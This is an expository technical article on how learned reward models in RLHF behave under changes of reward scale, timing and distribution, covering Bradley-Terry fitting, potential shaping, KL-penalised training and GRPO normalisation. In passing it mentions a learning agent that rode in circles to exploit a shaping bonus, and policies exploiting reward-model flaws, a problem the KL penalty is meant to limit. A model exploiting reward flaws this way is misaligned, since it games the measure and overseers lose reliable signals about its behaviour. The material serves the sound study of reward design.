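# Robustness of learned reward models to changes in reward scale and timing

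## What a reward model is and what it means to keep its ordering

A reward model is a learned function that gives an output, or a step of behaviour, a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system toward goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People mark which output they prefer in each of many pairs. The developers fit the reward model to those choices, then use it in place of people to score far more outputs than anyone could read.

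Those scores then train or select the behaviour of another system. So it matters whether a reward model ranks things as people would, and whether it still does so when someone rescales the rewards, moves them earlier or later, or applies the model to outputs unlike those in its training data. A reward model ranks single outputs by their scores and whole ways of behaving by the average score they receive, so "the ranking" can mean either. A change to the rewards can reverse the ranking of behaviours while leaving the ranking of outputs unchanged.

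### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark one answer out of ten, and they do it more reliably. Turning their choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, for which Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give taste tests and sports results as typical uses. Each team has a hidden strength, and its chance of beating another team is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ this gives

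P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95% of the time.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into one number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising, on average over the comparisons,

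loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that this method recovers the true parameters when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

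Developers mostly check a trained reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred output higher. (Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half.) Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that makes every gap between scores ten times too wide is as accurate as one that gets the gaps right.

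Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same winner. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the score as a reward at the end of each response and makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This training relies on average rewards, which depend on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

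### Policies, returns and regret

Lambert uses a thermostat to illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and physics determines how the room then warms or cools. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, such as "heater on below 70°F", gives the probability of each action in each state, and a language model is a policy over text.

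Theorists describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each starting state, the reward for each transition, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action.

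The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of behaviour, usually with less weight on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, at most 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35 when γ = 0.9 and in full when γ = 1. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over all possible outcomes. Regret is the true return lost by using the policy chosen under the learned reward instead of a better one. If the best available policy has a true expected return of 10 and the chosen policy has one of 7, the regret is 3.

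Standard RLHF for chat models drops most of this. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. Implementations usually set γ to 1, so the return is the score of the response.

### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt: if r(x, y) fits the data, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits equally well for any function c. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a proof written for a different prompt therefore gives no reason to think the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons, so a dataset that compares poems only with other poems gives no basis for ranking a poem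 against anything else.

Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't affect how policies rank if the prompts come from a fixed list, because every policy's average reward changes by the same amount. But if a response influences which prompt comes next, a policy can raise its average by steering toward prompts with larger constants, which can change the ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the scores, since a response that wins 73% of the time must lead by 1, but it does so by assuming how error-prone people are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the choice probability with an extra number that multiplies the returns and is larger for a more consistent judge. Doubling that number and halving all the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged.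 They also point out that, given unlimited data, noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. If a judge makes more mistakes on close calls, the error rate shows how close each call was, while perfect comparisons show only the order. This argument depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

When the training data are perfectly consistent, no finite set of scores is best. If the reward model already scores the chosen response higher in every training pair, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.13 for a gap of 2, and 0.02 for a gap of 4. Butler and Whelan cite the exact condition, which L. R. Ford found in 1957. Finite estimates exist if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every game against the other. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the simplest failure,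 a player with at least one win and no losses, whose estimated strength goes to infinity.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any given pair of responses, so the data don't show how often one would be chosen over the other. A network large enough to rank every training pair correctly will keep widening the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses until something external stops it. Developers commonly make just one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The scale of a finished reward model therefore depends partly on when its training ended.

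Even a well-measured choice frequency may be a poor guide to how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, removing an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to get the better response in a pair rather than the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. A model fitted to these payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to plain choices. This probably overstates the advantage of payment data, because the model fitted to payments was trained in the same units as the test.

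There may also be no single order to recover. If one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) observes that the Bradley-Terry model cannot express such cycles, even though pooling the choices of individuals with consistent preferences can produce them.

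### Ordering outputs and ordering policies

Suppose a reward model puts every response in the right order. Three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5. Policy A always gives the middle response. Policy B gives the lowest-reward response half the time and the highest-reward response the other half.

| | True reward | After rescoring |
|---|---|---|
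| Lowest response | 0 | 0 |
| Middle response | 1 | 1 |
| Highest response | 3 | 1.5 |
| Policy A (always the middle) | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B (lowest or highest, half each) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The output ordering, the ranking of single responses, is the same in both columns, and the rescored model has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but the policy ordering is reversed. Someone choosing between A and B by the rescored rewards would pick A and get half a point less true reward on average than with B.

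B beats A whenever the step from the middle reward to the highest is larger than the step from the lowest to the middle. Under the true rewards those steps are 2 and 1, but the rescoring shrinks the upper step to 0.5. To preserve the ordering of every possible pair of policies, a rescoring must keep all ratios between such steps. In this one-step setting, that means multiplying the rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant. This is a standard result of utility theory that Skalse and colleagues carry over to reward functions.

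A third policy, which always gives the highest-reward response, beats both A and B under either set of rewards, and a good training method would find it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that any two utility functions with the same ordering share their best policies when training carries no penalty for moving away from the starting model. So the example matters only if something, such as that penalty, keeps training from reaching the best policy.

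A network has limited capacity, and what it learns on one prompt generally affects its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Training had improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, and comparisons within a prompt don't show how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another. In their illustration, one candidate model corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, even though its total improvement is much smaller. They prove that no algorithm using only such wins and losses can pick the most preferred model from every possible set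 of candidates.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a harsher conclusion even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons. They treat a language model as a router that sends each query to one of a fixed set of skills, and assume it cannot tell all queries apart. In their smallest example, the model must use one of three strategies for all three queries. One strategy has the highest total utility because it is never far behind the best, though it comes first on no query. A count based on ranks gives it 3 points and a rival 4, so the rival is chosen. In general, for any method that learns from comparisons alone, there is some true utility under which the trained model falls short of the best attainable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that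 human preferences resemble such utilities.

Preserving output order is still useful. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward keeps the true order of responses, the best policy under that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, improves on that model as measured by the true reward. The proof assumes only that the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability and that the responses are not all equally good. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility results, because training can improve a model and still leave it well short of what it could have been.

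### Scale, timing and distribution

Developers often standardise rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) includes a proof that this makes two reward models identical if they differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Capping or squashing large scores changes their relative spacing, as the three responses show, and standardising does not undo that. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with the response's rank among the starting model's outputs. This rank stays the same under any rescoring that preserves order, but it discards the original spacing between scores.

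Reward timing changes when a developer switches from one score at the end of an answer to a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. It also changes when a system acts over many steps with a discount factor γ below 1. A reward of 1.2 three steps from now is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 if γ is 1, but at γ = 0.9 it is worth only 0.87, so the ordering reverses.

The distribution of a reward model's outputs changes whenever people use it on text unlike its training data. For example, Razin and colleagues tested reward models on responses they had paraphrased or translated. Training a policy has a similar effect because the policy begins to write things that no one compared.

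Each kind of change calls for different evidence. Researchers can prove how a given change of scale or timing affects the policy ordering, but only in idealised settings. They can also measure the distance between two reward functions, but the result depends on the coverage distribution, the set of transitions or outputs used for the comparison. Tests on fixed inputs, such as translated responses, are the easiest way to study a change of distribution, but they measure only output ordering. To see which policy a reward model produces, researchers have to train a policy on it. For systems in public use, the evidence is mostly what their developers choose to report.

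## Theorems on which reward changes preserve the ranking of policies

When a task ends after one action, the only reward changes that always preserve the ranking of policies are multiplying the rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant. Tasks with many steps allow more changes, because a designer can also move reward from one step to another without changing the ranking. The best-known theorem on this came from work on speeding up reinforcement learning.

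### Potential shaping

Learning is slow when the reward arrives only at the end of a task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Badly chosen additions change what the system learns to do. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

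Klassen gives a small example of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, with a reward of -1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still gives -1. Riding forward and back now earns 1 per round trip, so without discounting, a bicycle that does this forever collects more than the 100 at the goal.

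Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a forward move still gives a reward of 2, but a backward move now gives −4. The total reward for the round trip is −2, the same as with no bonus.

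The same cancellation happens along any course of behaviour. Over three steps the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum of discounted shaping rewards, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, the first term tends to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). A policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

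Suppose γ = 0.9 and a system in state A can either finish at once for a reward of 8, or move to state B for no reward and finish from there for a reward of 10. The returns are 8 and 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the potentials are 5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for the end state, the shaped reward is 8 − 5 = 3 for finishing from A, 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 for moving to B, and 10 − 10 = 0 for finishing from B. The returns are now 3 and 4. Both have dropped by 5, so the longer route's return is still higher by 1, although its reward now comes at the first step instead of the second.

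The potential of 0 at the end state matters. If it were 20 and the episode stopped there, the direct route would gain 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the longer route only 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, which is enough to reverse their order. Without discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end state.

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that this holds for any transition probabilities and any distribution of starting states. The designer therefore does not need to know how the environment behaves, but does need to know the discount factor, because the potentials cancel only if the shaping and the return use the same one. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

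Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can lead to worse policies without further assumptions about the environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the additions around some loop of states sum to more or less than zero, then in some environment they wrongly encourage or discourage going round it. If they sum to zero around every loop, and the system can get from any state to any other, then the total added between two states is the same along every path. If one state is given a potential of zero, the potential of each other state is the total added on the way there from that state.

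*Reward Shaping* calls this converse partial because it covers only additions to the reward that must be safe in every environment. In a single known environment, other changes may also be safe.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee also requires a potential that does not change over time, while many recent systems revise their guidance during training. If a state has a potential of 10 when the system enters it and 7 when the system leaves, part of the bonus never cancels, and the amount left over depends on the route. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials by using the same potential for a state when the system enters it and when it leaves.

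### The exact condition for ranking all policies alike

Keeping the optimal policies is a weaker requirement than keeping the whole ranking. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and −100, and these are changed to 0, −2 and −1. The first action is still the best, but the third now ranks above the second. Skalse and colleagues describe every reward change that keeps the optimal policies in a fixed environment. Each state can be given any new value, as long as the rewards are then set so that the optimal actions attain that value and all others fall short of it, by any margin. They suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire ranking, because practical training algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

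For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Positive scaling is the simplest change that preserves the ranking of policies. Doubling every reward doubles every expected return, so the ranking doesn't change, while multiplying every reward by −1 reverses it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this to show that numerical closeness is a poor guide to whether two reward functions rank policies the same way. If the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 preserves the ranking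 even though the new values are far from the original ones.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of the same action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a student solves the next exercise 80% of the time after a tutoring program gives a certain explanation. One reward function assigns 1 if the student solves it and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.8. Another assigns 0.5 for success and 2 for failure, which also averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If the two functions agree everywhere else, every policy has the same expected return under both, even though the second assigns failure a higher reward than success.

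Here the second reward function puts the outcomes in the wrong order but still ranks the policies correctly, the reverse of the three-response example, where rescoring kept the outputs in order but switched the ranking of the policies. The correct ranking here depends on the odds. With a weaker student, the second reward function would start to favour the explanation because of the failures it causes.

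A language model writing on its own allows little redistribution, because each word it picks determines the text at the next step. The next step depends on chance when a user replies or a tool returns a result. Skalse and colleagues add that no redistribution is possible if the reward can depend only on the state and the action.

Why are there no other harmless changes? A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which each transition's weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to make it. Take three policies with expected returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function. Some policy has weights that are two-thirds those of the worst policy plus one-third those of the best, so its expected return is 1 and it ties with the middle policy. A second reward function with the same ranking must keep that tie, and so it must also place the middle policy a third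 of the way from the worst to the best. The same reasoning applies to every policy, which means that the expected returns J₁ and J₂ under the two reward functions satisfy

J₁ = a × J₂ + b, with a positive.

To convert the second reward function into the first, we multiply its rewards by a. We then apply shaping with a potential of −b in every starting state and 0 elsewhere, which raises every expected return by b. The two reward functions now give each policy the same expected return, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that any remaining difference must come from shaping and redistribution.

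This theorem covers the one-step rule, because the constant c(x) that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt x is potential shaping, with a potential of −c(x) on the prompt and 0 at the end of the response. But adding a constant to the reward at every *step* can change the ranking when episodes can differ in length. In the example with states A and B, if 3 is subtracted from each reward, finishing at once returns 5 and the longer route returns −3 + 0.9 × 7 = 3.3. The longer route was better before the subtraction and is now worse.

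### What comparisons reveal

Comparison data never fully determine the reward function. They are still enough to rank policies if the reward functions that fit the data differ only in ways that don't affect the ranking. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of comparison can determine about the reward function, given unlimited data.

Suppose a judge compares two courses of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂ and chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with k for the judge's consistency. Skalse and colleagues call errors of this kind Boltzmann noise. If the judge prefers the first with probability p, the gap follows directly:

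G₁ − G₂ = (1/k) × log(p / (1 − p)).

With k = 1, a preference of 88% means a gap of 2.

If the judge may compare fragments of any length, these gaps in return determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The learner can ask the judge to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, so the gap equals the step's reward. This comparison is hard for a person to make, because it is unclear how to judge whether a sentence is better than no behaviour at all.

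Comparing whole trajectories is a more natural task for a judge but reveals less about the reward. The differences in return determine every return up to one shared constant, so they cannot rule out potential shaping whose potential is equal in all starting states. Skalse and colleagues let the judge compare trajectories with different starting states. If the judge only compares trajectories from the same prompt, the potential can also vary between prompts, which is harmless if the policy does not affect which prompt it receives. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) similarly concludes that a reward learned from demonstrations ranks all policies correctly if the demonstrator makes Boltzmann errors and the learner models them correctly.

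A judge who never errs gives only the order of the returns, and how much this order reveals about the rewards depends on the environment. For example, an environment might have a single state with two actions, worth 1 and 1.9, and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the action worth 1 twice returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the other action once. The judge reports a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards but not their scale. In another environment, the only rewarded step leads to a state where nothing more happens. The judge would give the same answers whether that step was worth 1 or 1,000.

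The last kind of data consists of choices between lotteries over whole trajectories. For example, a judge may be offered either the middle-ranked of three responses for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst. The judge takes the flip if the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, but refuses it if they are 0, 1 and 1.5. By varying the odds, the learner can find the chance of getting the best response at which the judge is indifferent, which is one in three for the first set of rewards and two in three for the second. Lotteries therefore reveal all the relative spacing between rewards. Ranking policies requires this information because a policy that acts with some randomness is itself a lottery over trajectories.

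| Data | What they leave open | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing, if k is known | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Always the scale; in some environments everything but order and sign | Only in some environments |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale and the same shaping | Only in some environments |
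| Choices between lotteries | The scale and the same shaping | Yes |

All five kinds of data also leave the rewards of transitions that never happen undetermined. For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower bound on how much remains undetermined, and they know that the true amount is larger in some environments.

### What the theorems assume

With unlimited data, the learner sees each pair often enough to know the exact preference probability. Real datasets usually hold one judgment per pair, so the reward model has to generalise between similar pairs. Large reward gaps are especially hard to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference means a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference means a gap of 6.9, but a hundred judgments would include about one for the lower-reward option in the first case and most likely none in the second.

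The noise must also have the assumed form. Suppose a judge picks the worse response 10% of the time, however large the gap in reward. For three responses ranked A, B, C, this judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 90%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons recovers the order, but its wrong assumption about errors leads it to space the scores evenly, about 1.6 apart, whatever the true rewards are. If the true rewards are 3, 1 and 0, a policy that gives A or C with equal chance is better than one that always gives B, but the fitted scores rate the two policies as equal.

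A general theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that a learner with a wrong model of the judge still ranks policies correctly if the judge's answers match what the model would predict for some other reward function that ranks policies the same way as the true one. For example, if the learner assumes k = 1 but the true value is 2, every fitted reward is twice the true reward. This is positive scaling, so the ranking doesn't change.

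A uniform error in k preserves the ranking of policies, but an error that varies by subject can reverse it. If the judge were twice as consistent about proofs as about poems, only the reward gaps between proofs would double. An improvement worth 1 to a proof would then be scored as 2, more than an improvement worth 1.5 to a poem, and a policy that makes the first improvement would overtake one that makes the second.

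The lottery result assumes that the judge values a gamble at its expected return. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of psychological research finding that people are often sensitive to risk. A cautious judge might choose the certain 1 over the coin flip between 0 and 3, and the learner would then place the middle response more than halfway up the scale.

All these results also concern one fixed environment with a finite number of states. A reward function that differs from the true one by S′-redistribution can rank policies badly if the transition probabilities change.

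### Where order is enough

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores for a single prompt, but choosing which of two language models to sample from means comparing their average scores, which also depend on the gaps between scores.

If the environment is deterministic and training adds no penalty, ranking trajectories correctly by return is enough to find the best policy, because that policy follows the highest-return trajectory from each starting state. Ranking individual steps correctly is not enough. Suppose one route has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 2 and 2, with no discounting. The second route is better, by 4 to 3. Raising the 3 to 10 preserves the order of the steps but makes the first route win by 10 to 4. Adding up the scores of separate reasoning steps can therefore rank solutions incorrectly even if the reward model orders the steps perfectly.

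When outcomes depend on chance, even the best policy depends on the spacing between rewards as well as their order. Suppose a medicine always brings partial recovery, while an operation brings either full recovery or none, with equal probability. If no recovery, partial recovery and full recovery are worth 0, 1 and 3, the operation is the better choice. If a learned reward model assigns them 0, 1 and 1.5, the medicine is the better choice. In the example with three responses, the best policy could always pick the one with the highest reward, but here no action guarantees full recovery. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as an exception for this reason, because most of the other data they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

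The result of training that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random also depends on the absolute scale of the reward. In the standard version, a policy choosing between two final actions whose rewards differ by 1 might take the better one 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises that to 88%. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only reward changes that always leave such a policy unchanged. Positive scaling keeps the ranking of policies by expected return but changes which policy this kind of training produces.

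## Reward scale when training penalises distance from a starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also makes the result of training depend on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards double and the penalty stays the same, the penalty has half as much weight relative to the rewards.

### The best policy under the penalty

The model from which reinforcement learning starts is the reference policy, written π_ref. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

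E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses y that π writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it rises as π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. With natural logarithms the unit of divergence is the nat, so β is the amount of reward that one nat costs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe the usual implementation, which subtracts β × log(π / π_ref) from the reward model's score for each response. The aim is to keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model or drifting towards text on which its scores are unreliable.

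The best policy under this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A short proof appears in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

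r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

If we put this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier and shows that no other policy achieves as high an objective.

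*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior over responses and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can give.

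For any two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one response rather than another by a factor that depends on the difference between their rewards. Rewarding a policy for staying random, as in the 73% and 88% example above, is the special case in which the starting model gives every response the same probability.

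The formula describes the result of ideal training, where the network can represent π* and training finds it. Practical algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective.

### Exchanging reward scale for penalty weight

Multiplying every reward by c turns exp(r/β) into exp(cr/β), which is the same as dividing β by c. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note more generally that the best policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio.

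Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, the better one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the better response by e² ≈ 7.4, so it gets 88% of the probability. If the rewards double and β stays the same, the factor becomes e⁴ ≈ 55 and the better response gets 98%.

| Rewards multiplied by | Same effect as a β of | Probability of the better response | Divergence (nats) |
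|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 99.97% | 0.69 |

The 98% policy has the higher average reward at either scale, as follows from the theorem on positive scaling. Doubling the rewards changes whether the extra reward outweighs the penalty for extra divergence. With the original rewards, the 88% policy scores 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.72 on the penalised objective and the 98% policy scores 0.98 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.68. With doubled rewards, the 98% policy scores higher, at 1.66 against 1.60.

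Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. The problem can also arise when a developer edits a reward model. For example, removing its preference for long answers usually also changes the overall spread of its scores. If β stays the same, a comparison of policies trained before and after the edit mixes the effect of removing the bias with the effect of the new scale. Lamparth and colleagues offer a version of the edit that corrects for the change in scale.

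The same exchange occurs when a developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds give the same result as one round with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this and confirms it experimentally for the reward model's own score. But the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. The formula can't explain that difference, which must come from the path training takes.

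Potential shaping and S′-redistribution remain harmless under the penalty, because they change neither the gaps between policies' expected returns nor the divergence.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also prove a converse for rewards that depend on the text so far and the next step. If two such reward functions have the same best policy at a fixed penalty weight, they differ only by shaping. Kim and colleagues warn that even an otherwise harmless shift can matter when data are limited, because it may affect how readily the policy tries unfamiliar responses.

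### Scaling that varies by prompt

As with the proofs and poems above, a multiplier that differs between prompts can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and policy A scores 1 more than policy B on the first and 0.6 less on the second, so A leads by 0.2 on average. Doubling the rewards for the second prompt increases A's deficit there to 1.2, and B then leads by 0.1 on average. Pairwise accuracy stays the same because the ranking of responses to each prompt doesn't change.

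If a network cannot improve on both prompts at once, training will now favour the one with the doubled rewards. Even if the network can treat each prompt separately, the multiplier matters because of the penalty. Multiplying the rewards for prompt x by c(x) changes the best policy for that prompt in the same way as dividing the penalty weight β by c(x).

Uneven labelling can put such multipliers into a reward model, because the fitted reward gaps depend on the error pattern that Skalse and colleagues analysed. For example, a history question and a medical question might each have two responses whose true rewards differ by 2. Annotators prefer the better history answer 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They know less about medicine and prefer the better medical answer only 73% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then 2 for history but 1 for medicine. With β = 0.5 and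 equal starting probabilities, the trained policy gives the better answer 98% of the time in history and 88% of the time in medicine. The policy improves less on the medical question because the annotators were less reliable there, even though the true reward gaps were equal.

Some developers vary the scale on purpose. Matrenok and colleagues studied training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An increase in p raises it at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is small when p is already high. They prove that the best penalised policy for pass@k is also the best policy for ordinary training with the reward on each prompt multiplied by

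k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the final policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem the final policy solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a problem are correct, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.5. Ordinary training raises the success rate to 88%, while training for pass@4 raises it only to 61%. Four attempts by the reference policy already succeed 94% of the time, so further improvement adds little to pass@4. The right choice depends on whether anyone will make four attempts and can recognise a correct one.

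The exact exchange with a per-prompt β holds for rewards of 0 and 1. For rewards on a continuous scale, the corresponding goal is the highest reward among k attempts. Matrenok and colleagues show that this goal requires a curved transformation of the scores, which changes the relative gaps between responses to the same prompt.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

For each prompt, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, draws a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) notes that this cancels any positive multiplier c(x) on the rewards, including one that comes from unreliable annotators.

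The division also introduces a multiplier of its own, 1/σ(x). If we treat σ as fixed and add the usual KL penalty after the division, the objective for a prompt is

E[r] / σ − β × KL = (1/σ) × (E[r] − βσ × KL).

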